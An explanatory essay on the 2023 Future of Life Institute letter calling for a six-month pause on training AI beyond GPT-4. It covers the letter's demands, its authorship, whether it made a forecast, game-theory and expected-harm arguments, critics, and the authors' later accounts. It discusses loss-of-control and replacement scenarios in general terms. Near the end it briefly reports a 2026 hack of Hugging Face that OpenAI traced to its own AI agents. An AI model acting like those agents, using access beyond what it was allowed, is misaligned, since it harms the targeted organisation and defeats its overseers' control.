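# How the authors and signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter later explained it

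## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and who wrote it?

"Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" asked every artificial intelligence laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published the letter in March 2023. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released the GPT-4 language model earlier that month. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and several of the most respected researchers in the field, but no laboratory paused. Critics now often cite the letter as a prediction of danger that did not come true, and several of the people behind it have since explained what they meant.

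The letter appeared as companies were racing to release AI products. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, was building OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine, and Google had rushed to release a rival chatbot, Bard. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) presented the letter as a response to GPT-4 in particular.

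### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that if the labs could not arrange one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

Training is the stage at which a developer fits a new model to data on thousands of specialised chips, before anyone uses it. A halt to training therefore leaves existing products alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, says that the pause covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market, and that it concerned "a very small pool of actors". FLI asked all the leading developers to halt together for at least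 six months.

FLI argued for the pause in the two paragraphs before the request. It began with the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement, endorsed by many AI scientists, that society should plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to its effects. FLI wrote that this planning was not happening, while laboratories competed to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control. It next asked four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. FLI then quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

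The letter asked AI laboratories to use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. They would do this with independent experts, and outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols. Systems that followed them were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, as precedent for this very demanding standard, but those principles set a much weaker one, requiring only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". FLI also wanted research to turn towards making current systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other qualities.

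Alongside this technical work, FLI asked developers to help policymakers put in place, at a minimum:

- new regulators with responsibility for AI
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic, and of tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
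- public money for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Legislatures would have to do most of this work, and FLI conceded in its question-and-answer page that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter calls for the measures to proceed in parallel with the pause, and does not make ending the pause conditional on them. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, went further, telling subscribers that FLI thought the measures should be in place before laboratories trained even larger models. Together with the concession about timing, this implies a pause much longer than six months, which the letter's words "at least" allow, though a casual reader of the headline would not have guessed it.

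The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed up on 12 April with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments. Stein-Perlman (2023) listed its seven recommendations in *FLI report*. They largely restate the measures above and add a firmer one, that governments regulate access to computing power. A moratorium is not among the seven headings.

The threshold was the weakest point in the letter's drafting. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out on the morning of 29 March that FLI had neither defined the "power" of a model nor explained how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint about the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI replied in its question-and-answer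 page that the measure could be training computation, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model, because most researchers regarded it as a good proxy for the model's power. A pause could then apply to every training run above a set amount, which fitted the letter's request that someone track large pools of computing power. However, FLI did not propose a figure, and OpenAI had not published the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, so an outsider could not have confidently supplied one.

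An earlier draft of the letter mentioned GPT-5 by name. Wired's first report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quoted the request as ending with "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5. Late on 29 March, Wired amended its story to match the final letter and noted that the earlier draft contained an error. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the denial at an MIT event in April, and The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quoted him as adding that training would not begin "for some time". Someone at FLI had evidently believed that GPT-5 was already being trained, which would help to explain the word "immediately" in the letter. If OpenAI's denial was accurate, the leading developer had no GPT-5 run to interrupt that spring, and a six-month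 pause would mainly have required it to promise not to start one.

### The authors

FLI said that its own staff wrote the letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and with the heads of several non-profits that work on AI, whom it did not name. It said the other signatories took no part and "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". This account comes only from FLI, but it dates from the week of publication, and other descriptions from that week agree with it. Wired attributed the text to FLI, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Bengio's own institute, Mila, described FLI as the initiator and Bengio as a co-signatory. FLI did not describe what Bengio or Russell contributed, so it is harder to say how much of the wording either of them influenced.

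Two physicists lead FLI. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, is its president and co-founder. Anthony Aguirre, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is its executive director. FLI named two scientists it had consulted, Bengio and Russell. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

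Gary Marcus and Elon Musk were among the signatories who, according to FLI, saw the text only when it was ready to sign. Marcus is an AI researcher and a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Musk, who then ran SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, had a longer history with OpenAI and FLI than any other celebrity on the list. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, was its biggest initial donor and, as Kahn recounted, broke with it and left its board in 2018. He had also given FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and his foundation was still a major donor when the letter appeared. He had incorporated his own AI company thirteen days before the date on the letter.

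That history led some people to suspect that the letter was Musk's project. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it, and called the idea that Musk was using it to slow down competitors "quite hilarious". Tegmark's statement settles who wrote the text but little else, because a donor can influence an organisation without drafting its letters.

The letter's wording is direct evidence of what Tegmark and Aguirre's organisation wanted to say in March 2023. It shows only what signatories who didn't write it, such as Marcus or Musk, were willing to put their names to. FLI itself warned that not all the letter's signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", so their reasons have to come from their own statements.

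In the letter's footnotes, FLI cited 12 pieces of research to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks. Four of the experts whose work it cited objected within days. One of the 12 was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three of its authors, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticised the letter publicly. Tegmark replied that by citing researchers, FLI meant only that it believed they supported that one sentence.

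### Publication and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has treated that as the release date ever since. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) counted the six months to 22 September. The public saw the letter about a week after 22 March. FLI had sent it out under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media before the agreed time. This is probably why Vice dated publication to Tuesday 28 March and GBH to Wednesday 29 March. By Tuesday night the list held more than 1,100 names, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Bengio and Tegmark spoke to reporters on Wednesday, and the question-and-answer page followed on Friday.

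Silicon Republic's *1,100 signatories call for a pause in training ‘giant AI systems’* (2023) gave a count of 1,125 signatories on 29 March. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800. The letter had 27,565 when FLI made a PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 5 May, more than 30,000 by September, and 31,810 by August 2026. Some pages from the first week, including FLI's own newsletter, already give the figure as 30,000. This does not match reporters' counts at the time, so the pages were most likely edited later.

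The first counts are also unreliable because people could add names to the form before FLI had checked them, and pranksters did. For a few hours while the letter was still under embargo, the names of Bill Gates and Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared near the top of the list. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell reports an email from Aguirre confirming that both signatures were fake and saying that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice also found impostors using the names of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

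In response, FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones so that its staff could catch up with the checking. The published total could therefore lag behind the number of people who had signed for a time. FLI stated on the page that it had directly verified the names near the top. A Reuters reporter confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

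The verified list included employees of companies that the pause would have applied to. The May 2023 PDF lists three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the prominent signatories, and one of them, Victoria Krakovna, also co-founded FLI. Vice found Microsoft staff on the list, but nobody from OpenAI. One genuine signatory, Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after adding it, as researchers began to argue over whether the letter made the right demands.

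## Did the letter predict that the next AI model would be dangerous?

FLI did not write in its letter that the next AI model would be dangerous, or that GPT-5 or any other particular system would cause harm by a particular time. It mostly used "can", "could" or "might" when writing about harm, and then moved on to demands. However, some of its wording suggests that it thought the danger might be close, so people had some reason to read the letter as a forecast.

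### The wording

The main sentences of the Future of Life Institute's letter are of four kinds:

| Kind of sentence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Claims about the present | Laboratories are "locked in an out-of-control race"; adequate planning "is not happening"; nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems |
| Claims about what AI can do | AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity"; advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" |
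| Rhetorical questions | "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?"; "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" |
| Demands | Pause at once; make the pause public and verifiable; develop powerful systems "only once we are confident" about their effects |

The argument for a pause has to come from the letter's claims about the present and about what AI can do, because questions and demands don't supply reasons by themselves. In the opening sentence, FLI wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. This is true if serious harm is possible, however unlikely. In the next paragraph, FLI added that current systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Together, the two sentences imply that systems at about GPT-4's level, or a little beyond it, can pose profound risks. That is a bold claim about the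 near future, but it is still a claim about what is possible.

The letter's footnotes don't add a stronger claim. To show that leading laboratories acknowledged the risks, the Future of Life Institute cited an interview in which Altman said he was "a little bit scared" and another in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, urged caution. Its examples of technologies that society had already paused were human cloning, changes to the DNA that people pass on to their children, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. Eugenics fits poorly, because most countries rejected it only after it had done great harm. But governments acted against human cloning because of moral objections and fear of what might go wrong, without anyone having to show that the next experiment would end badly.

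The letter's rhetorical questions are more alarming than its claims. FLI asked whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This implies that such minds are possible but not that they are near, and "eventually" suggests that they may not be.

The word "will" appears three times in the body of the letter. Two are in FLI's condition that powerful systems be built only once people are confident the effects "will be positive" and the risks "will be manageable". The third is in an unhedged prediction. At the end of its list of policies, FLI asked for institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". But FLI gave no date and was writing about AI in general, so the release of one harmless model could not disprove the prediction.

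Some later accounts presented the letter's possibilities as predictions. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* said the signatories warned that going ahead "would cause" profound risks, whereas FLI had written "can pose".

### Three arguments for a pause

The same demand can follow from three quite different arguments, and the letter contains material for all of them.

One way to read the letter is as an argument from a forecast: a model more powerful than GPT-4 will probably do serious harm, laboratories are about to train one, and a pause would prevent or reduce the harm, so they should stop. The demand for an immediate halt and the choice of the current best model as the threshold both fit this argument well. But the letter doesn't include the premise that harm is probable, so a reader has to supply it.

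The precautionary argument requires only that a more powerful model might do severe harm, that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule it out, and that waiting would do little harm compared with what could go wrong. On this argument, people should wait if they can use the time to make the systems safer. FLI stated most of this directly. It wrote that AI "can pose" the risks, that no one can predict or reliably control the systems, and that development should go ahead only with confidence that the risks are manageable. It also wanted that confidence to increase with the size of a system's potential effects, which is how a precautionary rule normally works.

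According to the coordination argument, developers have to stop together. Each might prefer to go more slowly, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the others and does little to make the world safer. They therefore need a joint pause that they can check, or a government that imposes one. This explains why the letter complained about a "race" and asked for a verifiable pause covering all the leading developers.

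### A pause as a precaution

Someone could support a pause while expecting the next model to be harmless. In an invented example, the model has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. If a pause would lose 5 units of benefit through delay, it is worthwhile when it removes more than a quarter of the risk. A pause that halves the risk, for instance, would prevent 10 units of expected harm.

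Anyone who accepts these numbers should support the pause but still expect nothing terrible to happen without it, because the next model would have only a 2% chance of doing harm. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point with a much higher estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He put the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future at 33%, and said he therefore expected things to turn out fine in most futures.

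The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of harm were 0.1%, the expected harm would be 1 unit, and a pause that did 5 units of harm would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. If the pause did 25 units of harm, perhaps by delaying medical research, it would not be worthwhile at 2% either. And if laboratories learned nothing during the six months that made the next model safer, the pause would postpone the risk without reducing it.

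One harmless release is very weak evidence against a 2% risk. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that each new model carries a 2% risk, and that it carries none. After one harmless model, their confidence in the 2% view should fall from 50% to about 49.5%. If the risks were independent, there would be about a 67% chance of twenty harmless models in a row even on the 2% view, and their confidence in that view should still be about 40% afterward. It would take more than a hundred harmless models to bring it below 10%.

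Alexander used the same 2% figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. His main example was a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and later 500 mg, but the patient takes both doses and is fine each time. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander argued that someone who warns that something may happen now has not made a failed prediction if it happens later.

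The analogy is a bit too favorable to FLI, because every drug is toxic at some dose. The doctor knows that a dangerous dose exists and is unsure only how large it is. Alexander thinks AI is similar, because it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous. A critic can agree with him and still doubt that larger language models lead to the kind of danger FLI described.

### A pause as a way out of a race

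The coordination argument works differently, as a standard example from game theory shows. Two companies must each decide whether to pause or race. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to company A, then to company B. The numbers are again invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

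A promise to pause doesn't solve this, since each company gains by breaking it, but a penalty for racing can. If the penalty is more than 1 unit, pausing becomes the better response to a rival that pauses. If it is more than 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Racing can only be penalized if somebody can detect it, which is a good reason for FLI to have asked for a verifiable pause that governments would impose if the companies did not.

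In the week the letter appeared, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote on its question-and-answer page that its "central hope" was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the laboratories would like a pause but "might feel competitive pressure to continue". FLI made this argument well before anyone could call the letter a failed prediction, so it did not invent the argument later to save face.

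In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi thought there was little chance that the next model would threaten humanity's existence, and he expected a six-month pause to barely slow progress. He was still glad of the letter, because a pause would show that laboratories could cooperate and make it easier for them to do so when it mattered more. He argued that people who want coordination later have to start while it still seems too early.

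The table doesn't include a probability of disaster, but the coordination argument still depends on there being a reason to slow down. Two companies that saw no danger or other drawback in racing would not value a joint pause at 3 and a race at 2. FLI's reason was its precautionary argument. The coordination argument explains why companies that accept that reason might keep racing anyway.

More recent evidence supports the claim about competition. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies cited intense competitive pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Willison, 2026). The signatories were a small, self-selected group, making up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count in *Frontier Lab Employee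 Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026). But they included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, so some of the people who were competing said openly that they wanted a way to slow down.

### Signs that FLI thought the danger was near

The best evidence for reading the letter as a forecast is that FLI asked laboratories to stop at the next model, rather than at some distant level of ability. An earlier draft even named GPT-5. The word "immediately" and FLI's reply to OpenAI, "That point is now", add to the impression. A reader could reasonably assume that FLI had doubts about the next model, just as they would assume a safety group had doubts about an airline's next flight if it demanded that the flight be grounded at once.

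The passage about losing control of civilisation also suggests that the next model could be dangerous, because it comes just before the request for a pause, with nothing in between to explain that loss of control might take decades or that the next model would probably be safe. In its question-and-answer page, FLI said it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". It immediately added that it might be wrong. Tegmark also talked publicly about when AGI might arrive, but the letter gives no date.

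For their student paper *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. They quoted an anonymous respondent to report that most did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". So at least one signatory thought that parts of the letter warned of an apocalypse. The sample is small and the paper has not been peer reviewed, but it suggests that many signatories were less worried about catastrophe than the letter's wording implied.

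These signs show that FLI thought the next model might be dangerous, and perhaps that it wanted readers to feel the danger was close, but not that it thought harm was likely. The precautionary argument also supports an immediate halt if the next training run might be the dangerous one, and the coordination argument supports one while few companies can compete. Bengio has denied that the letter called GPT-4 a threat in itself.

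The letter would have been clearer if FLI had separated its worries instead of putting them in the same paragraph under the same demand. As Zvi complained, propaganda and job losses are a different kind of problem from humanity losing control of its future, and they need different responses. In 2023 it was easy to defend a claim that the next model would produce more convincing propaganda, but much harder to defend a claim that it might take over.

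### The critics in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, some critics complained that the letter had no convincing forecast in it. One was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, he wrote that treating AI with extreme caution seemed "far from absurd", and that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind about a pause. Before joining, though, he had four questions for the signatories:

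- Would their reasoning have justified pausing almost any new technology, such as the printing press or radio?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
- How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
- Had they been mocking GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

The question about the printing press is a good challenge to the letter's worries about propaganda and jobs, because earlier technologies also spread lies and put people out of work. It is a weaker challenge to the worry about control. Early printers could not foresee the religious wars that followed, but they understood their presses, and a press could not act on its own. The question about mocking GPT applies more to particular signatories than to the text, in which FLI took GPT-4's abilities very seriously.

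The hardest question is when to resume. FLI's condition was confidence that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable, but FLI did not say what evidence would be enough. Zvi, who supported the letter, called this burden of proof his biggest worry and thought it close to a ban in practice. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, said the condition required "nearly perfect foresight". Without a clear stopping point, an argument for waiting can justify waiting forever, which makes six months a rather arbitrary choice. Aaronson thought that people who wanted a complete shutdown were at least consistent. They believed that AI could become to us what we are to orangutans, and that it would be safe to resume only when researchers could explain mathematically why their systems would do nothing bad.

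Aaronson wanted a reason to think that generative AI posed an unusually severe risk in the near term. He could imagine a story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with everyone dead, but it had too many gaps, and he could equally imagine one in which GPT-5 saved the world. This is a serious objection to the precautionary argument, because a 2% chance of a 1,000-unit benefit would cancel out the possible harm. FLI could reply that a pause only delays the benefit, while some harms are permanent. But it would still have to argue that the harm was at least as likely as the benefit, and it didn't do so in the letter.

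Bailey also grouped the letter with failed prophecies, including Bertrand Russell's fear of nuclear extinction and Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine in the 1970s, and concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". Past failures are a reason to look closely at a new warning, but they are little evidence about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten mocked this kind of reasoning by imagining somebody who had wrongly expected coffee to cause lots of problems, and asking why that would make AI safe.

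The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, later made a different complaint, treating the letter as a prediction that had failed. It wrote on 7 June that FLI had called for a pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity". Three years later, it said, AI had spread and improved, "yet humans are still around".

FLI never said that AI would destroy humanity by 2026. The closest the letter comes is a question about minds that "might eventually" replace us. Human survival is also a strange test of such a prediction, because nobody would be left to report the opposite result. A fairer criticism would be that laboratories have trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 and none has caused a loss of control of civilisation. That would be strong evidence against someone who said in 2023 that the next model would probably do so, but weak evidence against someone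 who put the chance at 2%.

The Internet Governance Project made a better argument in the same post. It said that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a large country that refused to comply. The same payoff table applies here, with governments added as players. The Project accepted FLI's account of the race but denied that anyone could impose the penalty that would end it.

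### What would count against the letter

If the letter made no forecast, it can seem that nothing could prove it wrong. An Astral Codex Ten reader raised this problem in response to Alexander's drug example, asking when someone who mistakenly believes that something is bound to happen eventually should stop believing it.

Alexander argues that when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we should lose trust much faster in someone who called it 98% likely than in someone who called it 2% likely. Someone evenly split between thinking each model carries a 50% risk and thinking there is no risk should be only about 11% confident in the 50% view after three harmless models. If the choice were between a 2% risk and no risk, their confidence in the 2% view would still be 48.5%. Rising danger complicates this, because the safety of today's model is weaker evidence about a much more powerful one. But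 people can use that excuse after every harmless release, and someone who keeps using it without ever lowering their estimate is no longer learning from the evidence.

A precautionary argument can also fail if its premises are false, whether or not disasters occur. If developers learned to predict what a model could do before they trained it, and to control it reliably afterwards, FLI's statement that no one could do so would become false. The case would also be weaker if progress levelled off before AI could do great damage, or if a trial pause produced no useful safety work. Evidence can also strengthen the case. Zvi said in 2026 that his view on whether to slow AI down immediately depended on the hack of Hugging Face that July, which OpenAI traced to its own AI agents.

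The coordination argument is easier to test. It would be weakened if a leading company stopped alone for a long time and lost nothing, because that would mean companies had never needed a joint pause. It would also be weakened if companies kept racing even though they knew all their rivals had stopped, because that would mean they did not want one. A company's refusal to pause while everyone else carries on is not evidence against the argument, since companies would do the same if the argument were correct.

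The letter's arguments can therefore be refuted, but FLI made this harder by not giving a probability of harm or saying what result would change its mind. A signatory who thought the next model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe could sign the same text as one who thought the chance was 2%. The models released since then should have changed the first signatory's mind a great deal, but the second's hardly at all.

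## What did Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute say the letter was for?

Tegmark and his colleagues at FLI gave two main reasons for the letter. In the spring of 2023 they mostly said they wanted competing laboratories to stop together and use the time to agree on safety standards. In September, when no laboratory had stopped, Tegmark said his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had already talked about the need for a public debate in the spring, but he does not seem to have said before September that he expected the request for a pause to fail.

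### Spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first explained the letter in detail on a question-and-answer page of 31 March 2023. Its "central hope" was that the companies racing to develop AI would stop and coordinate. FLI also had governments in mind, and thought the letter and the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" to carry out its policy proposals. It added that the letter had expressed "a huge undercurrent of concern" among researchers, business leaders, policymakers and the public.

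FLI called the page a live document that it would keep updating, so these sentences may be slightly later than the date on it. One sentence refers to signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, although Reuters had counted only about 1,800 names in total by 31 March. Either FLI edited the page afterwards or it was counting names it had not yet displayed.

FLI modeled the pause on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some of their experiments because the work might be dangerous. At the conference, scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules that let researchers carry out others safely. FLI argued that stepping back had built trust and sped up later progress. This suggests that FLI wanted AI laboratories to stop, write rules and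 then start again.

Tegmark told Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host, how he thought a pause could come about. Madhav's *Summary*, a listener's notes on the episode posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the recording to a few hours before FLI published the letter. If that is right, the episode is the best evidence of what Tegmark intended, because he did not yet know how anyone would respond. Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark* is a machine-made summary of the same episode. The two summaries are not transcripts, so they are better evidence of his argument than of his exact words.

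According to Video Highlight, Tegmark described the heads of the leading companies as idealistic people stuck in a "race to the bottom". He said an executive who wanted to slow down could not do so alone, partly because shareholders could replace them. Tegmark hoped the letter would put public pressure on the whole industry, giving every company an excuse to pause at the same time. He compared the race to overfishing, and gave arms control treaties as an example of how people had escaped similar traps. This is the coordination argument, with public pressure replacing the penalty in the two-company payoff table.

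Tegmark also complained on the podcast that there was little serious public debate about AI, despite its possible effects on humanity. Madhav understood him to think that a coordinated global pause was the only chance of making the necessary changes, and that enough public pressure could slow the race. Public debate was therefore part of the same plan as the pause, since people would have to talk about the danger before they could put pressure on companies. Tegmark didn't predict that the plan would work, but he didn't treat it as hopeless.

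On 25 April, Tegmark (2023) wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for Time magazine, that the pause was meant to allow people to put safety standards and plans in place. He wanted humanity's wisdom in managing AI to stay ahead of the technology's growing power. He noted that neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to the pause, and explained, "No player can pause alone."

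In the same essay, Tegmark compared advanced AI to an asteroid heading for Earth, and wrote that the first step towards deflecting it was "starting a broad conversation". By then he could see that the leading companies were not rushing to stop, so the essay is weaker evidence of his original intentions than the podcast. But he was already publicly asking for a conversation in the essay, about five months before he called it his key goal.

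FLI and Tegmark both had to answer the objection that a pause would let China catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they might be unable to control. Tegmark called the competition a "suicide race" that only the AI would win. But if six months is too short for a rival to catch up, it may also be too short to achieve much on safety. Tegmark's reply avoids this problem, but it will only convince people who already think that loss of control is a serious possibility. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the same objection, telling Americans that they could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

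### September 2023

The six-month pause that the letter called for would have ended on 22 September. That day, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* on the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2023) asked Tegmark what he had been trying to accomplish. Tegmark replied that there had been a lot of pent-up anxiety about AI, but people were afraid of being called Luddites if they talked about it. His "key goal" was to "make people feel safe having the conversation" about whether to slow down. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said, adding that the letter's success in starting a debate had overwhelmed him.

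Some of his colleagues gave similar accounts that week. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said in FLI's anniversary statement that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known. "We wanted to see how people responded," he added. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Euronews that FLI had not expected such a large response (Hurst, 2023, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*). In its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI conceded that a pause "never materialized" but credited the letter with starting the conversation about risks to humanity's survival.

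Aguirre was more interested in policy. He said in the anniversary statement that the letter "wasn't just a warning" because it had also proposed ways to develop AI safely. He wanted leaders to have the legal power and technical ability to halt development when it became dangerous, and complained that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". This fits the policies listed in the letter and the hope FLI expressed in March of channelling political will.

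In September, Tegmark still wanted a pause, but he had changed his mind about how to get one. In the letter, FLI had asked companies to stop first and write safety standards during the pause. Tegmark now wanted governments to set the standards first. Companies would then have to stop until they could meet them. "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause," he told the Guardian, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023). He compared this to US regulators requiring drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

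The new plan did not depend on companies agreeing to stop, which was sensible because they had not done so in the previous six months. It also had no six-month limit, because a company would have to wait until it could meet the standards. But Tegmark still excused the companies. The Decoder reported that he called their competition "a race to the bottom" and blamed it for their reluctance to pause, as he had before the letter came out.

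Aguirre also talked less about a six-month pause. In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he said he was "pretty hopeful" about the British government's coming AI safety summit, which he now saw as the best chance of "slowing down" development. Axios called this "a subtle reframing" of his original goal, which is fair because slowing down could mean much less than stopping. However, FLI had already asked governments to step in if companies did not pause quickly, so turning to them in September was not a new idea. Aguirre also argued that China's system of approving chatbots before release proved that governments could slow AI down if they wanted to.

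Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. He had an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Inflection, which built AI models. But annoying the people who ran AI laboratories was a real problem if FLI mainly wanted the laboratories to cooperate, and a much smaller one if it wanted to start a public argument.

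### Aguirre's case in 2024 and 2026

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that FLI had used the word "experiments" in the letter's title because the people who build these systems "do not know what capabilities, or risks, the next generation of AI will have". He said they know only that both will be greater than today's, and perhaps much greater. He accused even the more careful companies of planning to keep experimenting until a system was obviously dangerous, and to consider a pause only then. He argued that it might be too late to stop by that time.

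This is the letter's precautionary argument again. Aguirre did predict that the next generation would be more capable, but his critics would have agreed.

Aguirre wrote that the letter had represented concern about "massive risks", including terrorists using AI to build biological and chemical weapons. The letter doesn't mention weapons, but FLI had already described a 2022 experiment on its question-and-answer page in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead.

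Aguirre's opinion of the companies had changed more than his argument. In March 2023, FLI said it believed the laboratories would like a pause, and the following month Tegmark wrote that their leaders had "the best intentions". A year after the letter, Aguirre claimed that leading developers had "revealed beyond all doubt" that they cared most about speed and competitive advantage.

That conclusion is too strong if he based it only on their failure to stop, since even a company that wanted a joint pause would have had reason not to stop alone. Aguirre complained that the companies were "aggressively lobbying against regulation", which is better evidence of what they wanted. A company that was racing only because it could not trust its rivals should welcome a good rule that stopped them all, though it might still oppose a badly written one.

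In 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In June 2026, it returned to the 2023 letter after the AI company Anthropic urged developers to consider slowing down or pausing. FLI's *Statement* describes the letter as a call for a similar pause that "was not heeded". FLI then repeated the letter's four questions, which it said had "explained what was at stake".

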